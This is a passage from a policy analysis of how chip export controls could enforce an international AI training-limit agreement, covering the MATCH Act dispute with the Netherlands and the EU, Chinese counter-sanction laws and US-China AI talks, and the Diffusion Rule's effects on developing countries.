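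Critics could cite two provisions of the revised House text. One bars officials from granting an extension in a way that harms "the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to allied companies, which makes a national security measure look partly like commercial protection. The other requires the head of BIS to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers, setting out their new obligations and the penalties for breaking them, so ASML would receive its orders from Washington without the Dutch government's involvement.

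#### Example: ASML's calendar

Suppose the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026 and the Dutch do not change their rules.

- **Senate version:** the deadline falls on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. If officials sign the certification, ASML needs an American licence to service its machines in the listed factories, and American policy is to refuse it.
- **Revised House version:** the deadline falls on 28 August, or 27 October with the full extension. Nobody has to find that the delay is harmful.

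In 2023 the Dutch took about seven months to bring rules into force after the January understanding. At that speed, they would meet the House's deadline but miss the Senate's basic one. In 2023 they were also willing to act and had a much shorter list of machines to cover.

The servicing ban is the harshest part of the bill because it affects machines that ASML has already sold. It would gradually reduce the capacity a factory already has, while a ban on new sales would only stop the factory from growing. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice, so ASML's engineers at its headquarters in Veldhoven could not talk a Chinese technician through a repair.

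### Was voluntary alignment too slow?

The sponsors complain mainly about gaps between American and allied rules. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts's office says they want to ensure that adversaries cannot buy "chokepoint" tools they are unable to build themselves, whether from the United States or its partners. Senator Andy Kim, the leading Democrat behind the bill, argues in a statement reported by Manufacturing Dive that controlling advanced chips is not enough if China gets the means to make them. The deadline implies that the sponsors also think diplomacy closes these gaps too slowly.

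The record gives that argument some support. Almost two years passed between the American rules of October 2022 and Dutch licensing of the 1970i and 1980i. Chinese buyers used that time to buy more, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. A congressional investigation cited by Amuse on X found that five leading toolmakers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion to $26.2 billion over the same period. But some of the five are American, so the increase did not come only from allied companies taking business that Americans had given up.

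A public deadline would not remove the problem. A Chinese factory that knows its supplier may have to stop selling in 150 or 240 days has a strong reason to order early. The bill seems to be written with this in mind, since it requires officials who want an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. A violator of an AI agreement could also stockpile while five governments negotiated a list.

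### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law by 3 December 2026. According to Amuse on X, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the version with the 240-day deadline in April, by 36 votes to 8. It also describes Senate amendment 6585, which would add the version with the 150-day deadline to the annual defence bill. The two deadlines explain why some news reports give allies five months and others eight.

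Supporters of stricter export controls want to put them in the defence bill because it almost always passes. A scandal at Nvidia in November helped them by increasing suspicion that restricted chips were reaching China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) connects the scandal with a push by both parties to include the controls in the bill. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, expects a vote around mid-December and thinks the defence bill is unlikely to fail, according to Metronieuws' *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). His government is trying to have the controls separated from the bill.

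The bill also has American opponents. In October the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and SEMI, which represents chip-equipment companies, asked Senate leaders to reconsider the defence bill's export-control amendments. They warned that technical definitions written into law go out of date and that rigid rules would damage cooperation with allies. The White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. Amuse on X, which opposes the bill, reported both requests.

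If the bill fails in December, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Getting a hearing would probably be no harder then. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, was an original co-sponsor.

### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government had opposed the bill since at least May, when it said it wanted to remain responsible for its own export controls and preferred to judge licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). In November, a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that the central problem was the bill's extraterritorial reach. The spokesperson argued that each state decides its own national security policy and export controls, and that extraterritorial measures between partners conflict with that principle. UA.News' *Netherlands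 rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China* relayed Politico's report in English.

On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He said he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If the bill passed, the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Bloomberg and Reuters, reported these plans in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* and presented them as evidence of American "hegemony".

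Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden quickly backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister said the EU would "have a response" if the US bill affected European companies, as The Straits Times reported in *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. President Emmanuel Macron called the American approach coercion, according to UA.News' *EU criticizes US bill on control of European chip exports*.

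The Dutch parliament then wrote directly to Congress. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) describes this as an unusual step for one parliament to take towards another. In the letter, Dutch members of parliament argued that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

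Šefčovič said that both sides wanted to prevent the misuse of advanced technology and that the EU was ready to coordinate more closely "on an equal footing". The Europeans thus accept the aim of the controls but object to the way the United States would enforce them. If they took the same view of an AI agreement, American coercion would damage its legitimacy less than the critics fear.

The loudest objections to the bill have come from Europe, but it would apply to Japan too. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, according to the Hindustan Times. The Japanese government therefore has at least as strong a commercial reason to object.

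### Sovereignty or sales?

Washington could reply that the Dutch are protecting ASML's business and presenting this as a matter of principle. Estimates of how much ASML stands to lose differ.

| Period | China's share of ASML's business | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 33% of revenue of €32.7 billion | €10.8 billion |
| January to September 2026 | 19% of revenue | |
| 2026, company forecast | About 20% of revenue of €44–45 billion | €9 billion |

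IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives the 2025 figures, and *ASML Aktie*, an article on the German investor site Aktiencheck, gives the forecast. The Dutch broadcaster NOS put the share at about 30 per cent in late November, which fits 2025 better than 2026. The figures mostly describe different years, so they conflict less than they seem to. China's share fell sharply mainly because ASML's other sales grew, and sales to China are expected to fall by less than a fifth in euros.

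ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing its machines in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. These figures look high for servicing alone. Servicing and upgrades for customers worldwide brought in about 28 per cent of ASML's third-quarter sales (€3.3 billion of €11.7 billion). China would have to account for half of that to reach 14 per cent of revenue, but it accounts for only about a fifth of total sales. Dassen's estimate probably includes machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if nobody could maintain them.

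ASML might also recover some of the loss. It expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what it can produce, and Aktiencheck suggests it could offer the freed delivery slots to other customers. This would do less to replace lost servicing revenue, which comes from machines already installed in China.

The Dutch government objects both to the United States making the decision and to the content of the bill. Lost sales alone don't explain its resistance, because it has accepted such losses from its own restrictions several times, most recently in 2024. It also wants to assess each sale, and the bill would replace that with near-automatic refusal. Either objection could be met without the other. If Congress narrowed the bill to machines the Dutch already control, ASML would lose little, but the Dutch government would still have lost the right to decide. If the Dutch adopted the whole ban themselves,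 they would keep that right, but ASML would lose the same sales.

Other European governments' support for the Dutch helps show that the sovereignty objection is more than a cover for commercial interests. Germany has a commercial stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers, but Portugal has no comparable company and still backed the Dutch. Portugal may have acted out of general solidarity with another member state, but it is very unlikely to have acted to protect ASML's profits.

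Sjoerdsma also argued that the United States is inconsistent, because it still allows sales of some advanced AI chips to China while demanding tighter controls on its allies' machines. This resembles the complaint that Washington would escape the penalty it imposes on others, and Congress could fix the inconsistency more easily than the jurisdiction problem.

### Two European legal defences

If Congress passes the bill, two EU laws could apply, one aimed at companies that obey foreign orders and the other at the governments that give them.

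#### The blocking statute

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and a company can sue to recover losses those laws cause it.

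The MATCH Act is not on the list, but the Commission could add it unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. If it did, ASML would face an American penalty for servicing a machine in China and a European one for refusing to service it because of American law.

Experience suggests that the American penalty would influence companies more. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU added the restored American sanctions to the statute's annex, but large European companies, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway. The statute also does not oblige a company to do business with anyone, so a company can stop for commercial reasons. A court would have to determine whether those were its real reasons.

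The bill would also give Washington a way to largely bypass the statute. The Commerce Department could restrict the use of American components in ASML's machines instead of giving orders to ASML. If BIS forbade ASML's American subsidiary Cymer to supply lasers for machines going to China, ASML could no longer complete those machines, even if European law left it free to sell them.

#### The anti-coercion instrument

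The EU's anti-coercion instrument, which took effect in December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy that is theirs to decide. The MATCH Act fits this description closely, since it would threaten controls on Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changed its export law.

The procedure has several stages:

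1. The Commission examines the case, normally for no more than four months.
2. The member states decide whether coercion has taken place, normally within eight weeks. This needs a qualified majority, so no single government can block it.
3. The EU tries to negotiate an end to the measure.
4. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, including tariffs, limits on access to public contracts and restrictions on exports.

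The first two stages could take about six months, longer than the Senate's 150 days but shorter than the House's 240. A threat is enough for the EU to begin the process, so it could start before any American order reached ASML.

Restricting exports of ASML's chipmaking machines would be Europe's strongest countermeasure. Elon Musk has thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries for Tesla's planned chip factory in Texas, and Intel designed its next manufacturing process around ASML's most advanced machines. Withholding the machines could bring American retaliation in other sectors, so European governments may find it more useful to threaten restrictions than to impose them.

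Both laws would matter most if the United States tried to enforce an AI agreement against a European state that had not ratified it. If the EU's members had accepted the agreement, they could write its penalties into European law, and there would be no foreign order to block.

### Is the resistance a form of bargaining?

Amuse on X predicts that the Dutch will make a deal. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In the newsletter's imagined deal, Jetten would offer to stop servicing the most capable ASML machines in several Chinese factories at once and to share intelligence about who uses the others, in return for keeping case-by-case licensing for older factories.

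Several facts fit this view. The Dutch have objected before and then aligned with the United States. Their government has not threatened to loosen its existing controls on China. Sjoerdsma's fallback is to ask the administration not to enforce the bill, and after the ministers' meeting he welcomed American willingness to keep talking. A government preparing for a serious confrontation would probably talk less about American discretion over enforcement. Objecting before a vote also carries little risk, and a stronger objection lets the Dutch ask for more when they give way.

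But public resistance can also make it difficult for a government to give in. Jetten would find it harder to accept an American order after his parliament had written to Congress and five EU governments had taken his side. The EU has also made this a dispute about principle, so a deal that protected ASML but conceded the American claim to jurisdiction would set an awkward precedent for Brussels.

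If the Dutch are resisting in order to bargain, their resistance is a stronger argument against the bill than against American pressure in general. They have a reason to make offers if the president can accept allied rules that fall short of the American ones. Under the House text, officials could not use an extension to settle for such rules. Amuse on X argues that the Dutch would then do better to lobby Congress, seek support from Brussels and wait to see whether anyone enforced the law. The bill's defenders reply that a fixed deadline makes the American threat more believable. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on whether the Dutch can offer something Washington wants more than a complete ban.

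### What the episode suggests for an AI agreement

Allies complied with US pressure in 2023 and 2024 and openly resisted it in 2026, but this does not prove that they have become less willing to give way, because the demands changed too. The earlier ones covered a few types of machine, and officials made them largely in private. The MATCH Act would cover a much wider range, ban servicing, and set a public deadline in law. The Netherlands has also changed governments. With only one case of compliance and one of resistance, we cannot tell which of these differences mattered most.

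The MATCH Act is also a harsh test for American enforcement, because no international agreement backs it and it places no limit on American AI companies. Under an AI agreement that bound the United States, the Dutch government could tell its voters that ASML was losing sales because of a rule that American companies also had to obey. That would make the same order easier to defend, although the objection to American jurisdiction would remain if parliament had not approved it.

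The 2024 handover is a useful precedent for letting American powers lapse once an ally has legislated. The MATCH Act has a similar handover clause, but an ally has to adopt almost the entire American policy to qualify. An agreement could require only that each chokepoint state cut off a country that inspectors find in violation, and leave ordinary sales to national licensing. The Dutch could then keep their case-by-case approach for every customer within the limits.

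ASML would probably comply under any of these arrangements. In 2023 it applied for American licences while Dutch politicians were still arguing about whether Washington had the right to require them. Dutch help with tracing smuggled chips is less certain. The government has not said that it would withdraw that help if the MATCH Act passed, and nobody will know whether it would until Washington tries to enforce the Act.

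## Whether China would join or keep an agreement enforced by the United States

China's reaction to American enforcement matters more than any ally's, because an agreement without China would leave some of the most important training runs unlimited. Chinese companies are the closest rivals of the American AI laboratories, and American orders are meant to slow China down. Dutch ministers object to those orders even though they largely share the orders' purpose.

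### What Beijing says it wants

Xi Jinping announced China's basic position in October 2023, a day after Washington had tightened its chip controls. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* is a short statement of principles, and several of them conflict with American enforcement:

- All countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI.
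- China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".
- Countries should make decisions by consensus, and discuss an international AI institution within the United Nations.

The text names no country, but it clearly refers to American chip controls. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would probably count as an exclusive group too, at least while China was outside it.

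None of this rules out limits on AI. In the initiative, China also calls for AI that always remains under human control and can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". The initiative does not say whether foreigners would do the monitoring, and it does not mention a training limit or a penalty for breaking one.

Officials have repeated the same points since. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and a month later Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, summarised the address in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*. Sun said Xi wanted countries to take AI's risks seriously and to form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Sun added that some AI models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure.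 He called the United Nations the main channel for AI governance, although China has also set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

Requiring consensus for every penalty would also protect China, because an accused government could block its own punishment. China already has a veto in the UN Security Council. A defender of American enforcement could fairly say that Beijing is asking for an agreement that nobody could enforce against it. MIRI's draft treaty would let China block penalties against itself, but its two-member council would conflict with Beijing's complaint about a few countries dominating AI.

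### Chinese laws against foreign orders

China has also passed laws that penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions. Two date from 2021.

The Chinese commerce ministry's January 2021 rules on "unjustified" extraterritorial law cover foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from dealing normally with companies in a third country. American control of a Dutch sale to China fits that description. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, is broader. It forbids any organisation to carry out a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or companies, and it lets the government freeze assets, refuse visas and ban transactions. Regulations issued in March 2025 detail how officials apply it.

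#### Example: a toolmaker that stops its repairs

Suppose the United States orders a Dutch toolmaker to stop servicing machines in a Chinese factory, and the toolmaker has a subsidiary in China.

1. The factory has to report the restriction to the commerce ministry within 30 days.
2. If officials find the American law unjustified, the ministry can issue an order that forbids compliance with it.
3. If the toolmaker still refuses to send engineers, the factory can sue it in a Chinese court for its losses. The subsidiary's assets are within the court's reach.
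4. Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, the government could also bar the toolmaker from doing business in China.

These laws resemble the European blocking statute, but China can enforce them more strongly because it can shut a company out of its market. That threat is weaker in this example because the American order has already taken away part of the toolmaker's Chinese business.

The laws are a greater obstacle to the override design than to the consent design. Chinese officials could easily call a cut-off unjustified if BIS alone had ordered it, but they would struggle to do so if China had ratified an agreement that made the cut-off the penalty for breaking it.

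China added more regulations in 2026, and the US government warned investors about them. On 1 December a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry responded that the provisions were defensive and did not target particular countries, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*. China's foreign ministry called such laws "the legitimate right of a sovereign state", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM firmly opposes US for introducing restrictive, discriminatory regulations*.

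However, Beijing does not object to extraterritorial law on principle. In October 2025 it announced that it would require licenses for some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths, a rule much like the FDPR. It suspended most of the rule the following month.

### Why a threat needs a promise

A threat to cut off China's chips gives Beijing a reason to obey a training limit only if obeying would keep the chips coming.

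Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that the power that makes a state's threats believable can make its assurances less so. A strong state can easily carry out its threat, but it can just as easily carry it out after the target has given in. From Beijing's side, the difficulty looks like this:

1. Washington tells China to keep its training runs under the limit or lose its chips.
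2. Beijing asks whether compliance would remove Washington's reasons for withholding chips. The controls came before any agreement, and they also serve to keep the United States ahead. A China that respected the limit would still be a rival.
3. It asks whether complying would leave it weaker. By then it would have shown inspectors its data centres and given up its largest training runs. Washington could demand a lower limit next, or something that has nothing to do with AI.
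4. It asks who could hold Washington to its word. BIS can change its rules without notice, and a new president can drop an old one's commitments. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping it.

There is some evidence for step 2. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described military AI as a matter for agreement, but chips and the race for the best models as a matter of competition. An agreement on training would cover the chips and models that he placed under competition.

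#### Example: a stronger threat that deters less

The numbers are illustrative and use the same units as before. China would gain 40 by cheating and lose 100 from a full cut-off, and inspectors would detect 60 per cent of violations.

| Who decides | Chance of a cut-off if China cheats | Chance if it complies | Loss that cheating adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several governments together | 54% | 10% | 44 | Complies |
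| Washington alone | 60% | 25% | 35 | Cheats |
| Washington, which keeps its controls regardless | 100% | 100% | 0 | Cheats |

When Washington decides alone, it is certain to punish any cheating it detects, which makes the threat stronger. But Beijing also thinks Washington is more likely to cut off its chips for some other reason, and this second effect outweighs the first. When cheating carries a 54 per cent risk of being cut off, China complies only if it puts the risk of being cut off despite complying below 14 per cent.

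The result depends on how much more Beijing would fear a wrongful cut-off if Washington could act alone, and nobody has measured that. If the risk of being cut off despite complying rose only from 10 to 15 per cent, Washington acting alone would still deter violations.

China already has almost no licensed access to the most advanced chips. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the best that Chinese companies could buy under licence. Threatening to withhold better chips would change nothing for them, so an agreement would have to offer to restore access. Even that offer may have limited appeal, because Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200, which he put down to China building its own chips. Buyers may also be reluctant to depend on a supply that Washington can stop.

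### Assurances so far

American officials have tried to reassure Beijing in words. On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said, "We are not pursuing the strangulation of China." He also said that Washington insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region and was open to making a deal, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

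On the same date, the Chinese commerce ministry published a list of American measures it considers hostile. According to UDN, the list included the new limits on renting computing power abroad, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, wider restrictions on investment and more than twenty measures by the American telecoms regulator. The ministry said the limits on renting computing power were an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

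Washington gave up nothing when Colby made his statement and would lose nothing by abandoning it. Beijing would have more reason to believe an assurance that would be painful for Washington to break. For example, Congress could write into law which controls would end once inspectors had cleared China, or other governments could have a vote on any new cut-off. Washington also has a reason to keep its promises because Beijing could respond to a broken one by restricting rare earths. If the United States no longer depended on China for rare earths, it could carry out its threats more safely, but Beijing would have less reason to believe its promises.

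### The 2026 dialogue

China was willing to discuss AI while the US chip controls were in place, which suggests that American coercion does not make cooperation impossible.

In September 2026 the two governments held an AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations for the first time (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to continue it and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that they had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese account kept calling it AI.

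When asked whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson reaffirmed the UN's role as the main channel and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

Both sides planned another round of talks in November. Bessent expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed a more formal agenda. It included shared grades of AI risk and a procedure for reporting a loss of control over a model, with deadlines and consequences for a side that did not report.

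#### What November produced

Three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced limits on renting advanced chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

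When Xi received Trump, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This Chinese account of their talks does not mention chips or a binding AI agreement.

Bessent then said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

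The US–China AI dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 3 December, there were no public reports that it had taken place.

### Why a dialogue proves little about a treaty

The dialogue requires neither government to give up anything. Both can attend every session and keep training whatever models they like, so their participation is little evidence of whether they would keep a stricter agreement. Downs and colleagues make the same point with a school orchestra, whose good performance of easy music does little to show how it would manage a harder piece. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, described the September summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

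The talks with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent don't test whether China would accept American enforcement, because they have no rules to enforce. Chinese officials can discuss incident reports with him while still condemning the chip controls. Under a training limit enforced by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, they would have to accept those controls as the penalty for breaking a rule.

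China may also have attended the September dialogue to keep broader talks with Washington going, whatever it thought of AI governance. The dialogue was part of negotiations about tariffs and investment, and Beijing wants concessions from Washington on trade and Taiwan.

In November, Washington tightened its chip controls days before a summit, and China protested but did not cancel the meeting. This suggests that American pressure does not automatically end cooperation, at least when cooperating requires little of either side and the summit matters for other reasons. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still expected the new controls to test the détente. The Brookings scholar Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

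A narrower obligation would be a better test. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both accepted a duty to test models and share the results, each would be taking on a burden and trusting the other's evidence, though this duty would still demand much less than a limit on training.

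### Three reasons China might refuse

If China refused an agreement enforced by the United States, critics would blame the enforcement. Beijing might have refused anyway.

Beijing's stated objection is that American enforcement is illegitimate, and different officials have said this to different audiences since 2023. We would expect that consistency whether they believe the objection or merely find it useful. China's conduct fits this objection only loosely, since it wrote its own extraterritorial rule for rare earths and was willing to discuss AI with Washington outside the UN.

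**China fears falling behind.** A limit on training could lock in whatever lead the United States has at the start. The 2023 initiative objects to coercive measures in its passage on equal rights to develop AI, not in its passage on national sovereignty. In December, the commerce ministry likewise accused Washington of holding back Chinese AI. Sun described a plan to build a "smart economy" by 2035. Beijing also has little reason to think the United States would bind itself, because Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

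China distrusts verification, though the evidence for this is thin. Inspectors who can count the chips in a data centre can also learn what the data centre does, and some Chinese data centres presumably do military work. The commentary by Yuyuan Tantian proposed consequences for a side that fails to report an incident, but that is not an official Chinese position. A government with a duty to report incidents can still choose what to reveal, but it loses much of that choice once inspectors are inside the building.

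China's objections to US enforcement seem to come mainly from fear of falling behind in AI. Beijing's complaints about coercion are nearly always about measures that slow Chinese development, and it has been willing to talk despite those measures when talking did not set it back in the AI race. This judgement is tentative because nobody has offered China an agreement that bound both countries equally, so it has never had to choose between its principles and its position in the race.

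#### What would tell them apart

Each explanation predicts that China would accept some offers and refuse others.

| Main reason for refusing | An offer China should accept | An offer it should still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| American enforcement is illegitimate | The same limit, enforced by a body in which China has a real vote | American enforcement, even with a generous supply of chips |
| Fear of falling behind | A limit that stops American companies first, or that comes with better chips | Any limit that freezes the present gap, whoever enforces it |
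| Distrust of verification | A limit that outsiders can check without entering Chinese sites | Foreign inspectors, even from the UN |

Negotiators could learn a good deal about Beijing's objections by changing one term at a time. If Beijing rejected American enforcement and then accepted the same limit under joint control, that would be strong evidence for the critics' view that American enforcement is the obstacle. If it rejected both, it probably objected to the limit itself or to the inspections. Its answers would still be hard to interpret, because it might turn down an offer of chips that it did not believe, or refuse a first offer in the hope of a better one, as any government might.

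Researchers could test public opinion in a similar way, with a survey that describes the same AI limit to randomly chosen groups of Chinese respondents and varies only the enforcer, for example the United States, the UN or a joint council. A sharp drop in support when the enforcer was American would be evidence of a backlash. It would not show what the government would do, since Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, and respondents may give answers they consider safe. But a backlash would still matter, because leaders who had told the public for years that American controls were bullying would find it awkward to agree to them.

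American enforcement would decide whether China joins only if the first explanation is right. If China mainly fears falling behind, a limit that also held American companies back would help more than shared control, though giving China a vote might help it trust that those companies would be held back. If China mainly distrusts inspectors, better ways to verify compliance from outside would help more than changing who enforces the agreement.

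### Keeping the agreement after joining

If China joined because the agreement also bound the United States and because it expected to get chips, the chips would give it a reason to stay only while it needed them. China's own chip production may reduce that need. A dispute could also end the agreement even if no one had exceeded the limit.

Suppose that two years into the agreement, inspectors have found no violation by either side. The US Treasury then sanctions a Chinese AI company for stealing trade secrets, as it did with Chinese start-ups in 2026. American officials regard this as ordinary law enforcement, unconnected to the agreement. Beijing, which listed such sanctions alongside the chip controls in December, regards it as punishment despite its compliance and suspends inspections in protest. Washington treats the suspension as a violation and cuts off the chips.

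The drafters could reduce this risk by listing which American measures count as penalties under the agreement, and by requiring any new restriction on Chinese AI companies to go to an outside panel before it took effect. Washington would probably resist, since the panel could delay sanctions Washington wanted for reasons unrelated to training limits. But without a rule like this, Beijing could not tell whether a new American restriction was a penalty or part of ordinary rivalry, and would have to treat each one as a sign of whether complying was still worthwhile.

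## Whether developing countries stay out of American-led arrangements

China trains leading AI models and makes some of its own chips. Most developing countries do neither, so a limit on training would restrict them very little. An AI agreement would affect them mainly through its penalties, because their hospitals, banks and ministries need advanced chips to run models others have trained. A government outside the agreement could lose the right to buy those chips in quantity. It would also have to live with rules others had written. MIRI's draft treaty starts with two governments on its council, and the nine founders in Forethought's plan are all rich countries.

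An agreement would need different things from different countries. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a data centre campus large enough to train the most advanced models, so inspectors would need access to it. If the UAE stayed out, the agreement's training limit would not cover that campus. Togo has little computing power to inspect, but it could sign the agreement, vote for it at the United Nations, and provide some evidence that the rules belong to more than a few rich states. The limit might hold without Togo and fifty countries like it, but the members could hardly claim to represent the world.

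The Gulf states are rich, but they import their AI chips and belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have set how many AI chips almost every country could buy. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers.

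| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Practically unrestricted |
| Two | Most of the world, including India, Singapore, the UAE and many NATO members | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or twice that with an agreement with Washington |
| Three | Adversaries, including China | Practically none, as before |

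The cap had exceptions. A company based in a tier-two country could apply for a special status if it made security commitments that Washington could verify and promised not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. Chips it bought under that status would not count towards the country's cap. American cloud companies could also build abroad, but they had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one tier-two country.

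#### Example: the same cap in two countries

If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the cap of 50,000 chips corresponds to a 75-megawatt data centre. The campus that the UAE and the United States announced for Abu Dhabi in 2025 is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, about 67 times as much. Under the cap, nearly every chip in it would have needed an exemption, which Washington could have refused.

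Togo could have bought chips for years without coming near the cap of 50,000. It could complain about being ranked below Belgium, but the cap would not have stopped anything it was likely to build. Carnegie similarly assessed that the rule mainly affected the few countries with the ambition and ability to build major data centres.

#### What the critics objected to

India, Singapore and the UAE objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026).

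Raj Shekhar, who works for India's software industry association, made the Indian case in more detail. He counted about 150 restricted countries with nearly three-quarters of the world's population. India was one of them, although it belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. He thought the rule was already spreading distrust and would make it harder for countries to cooperate on governing AI responsibly.

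Shekhar accepts some conditions on access to chips and AI infrastructure. He found the earlier controls on China understandable, and he would accept controls on countries that help China evade them, if there was evidence. He also suggests that Washington make its help with AI infrastructure conditional on cooperation over AI safety. He objects to the rule because it restricted countries that had done nothing wrong. An agreement that cut off only states that inspectors had found in violation would largely avoid this objection. However, he represents an industry that wants chips, and the Indian government might want more than that.

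The UAE had accepted intrusive American terms for chips before the Diffusion Rule existed. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for AI chips bound for several Middle Eastern countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It granted some after months of talks, during which G42, an Emirati AI company, sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner.

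Some of the loudest opposition to the rule came from within the United States. Oracle called it the most destructive ever to hit its industry. Other companies argued that countries subject to the caps would buy from Huawei instead, and the Biden administration replied that there was no evidence China could export AI chips in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment warned that other nations might see the rule as "the coercive imposition of U.S. values".

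The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its caps. We therefore know which governments complained, but not what they would have done if the caps had taken effect. Countries could not join the rule or stay out of it, and none faced a real choice between living under a cap and signing an agreement to double it.

### What replaced the tiers

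In 2025 The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* predicted a new worldwide licensing system, with bilateral agreements to keep chips from reaching China. The United States has instead adopted separate measures. It negotiates large projects country by country, as it did with the Abu Dhabi campus. The Commerce Department's American AI Export Program offers packages of American chips, models and software, and the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for five countries.

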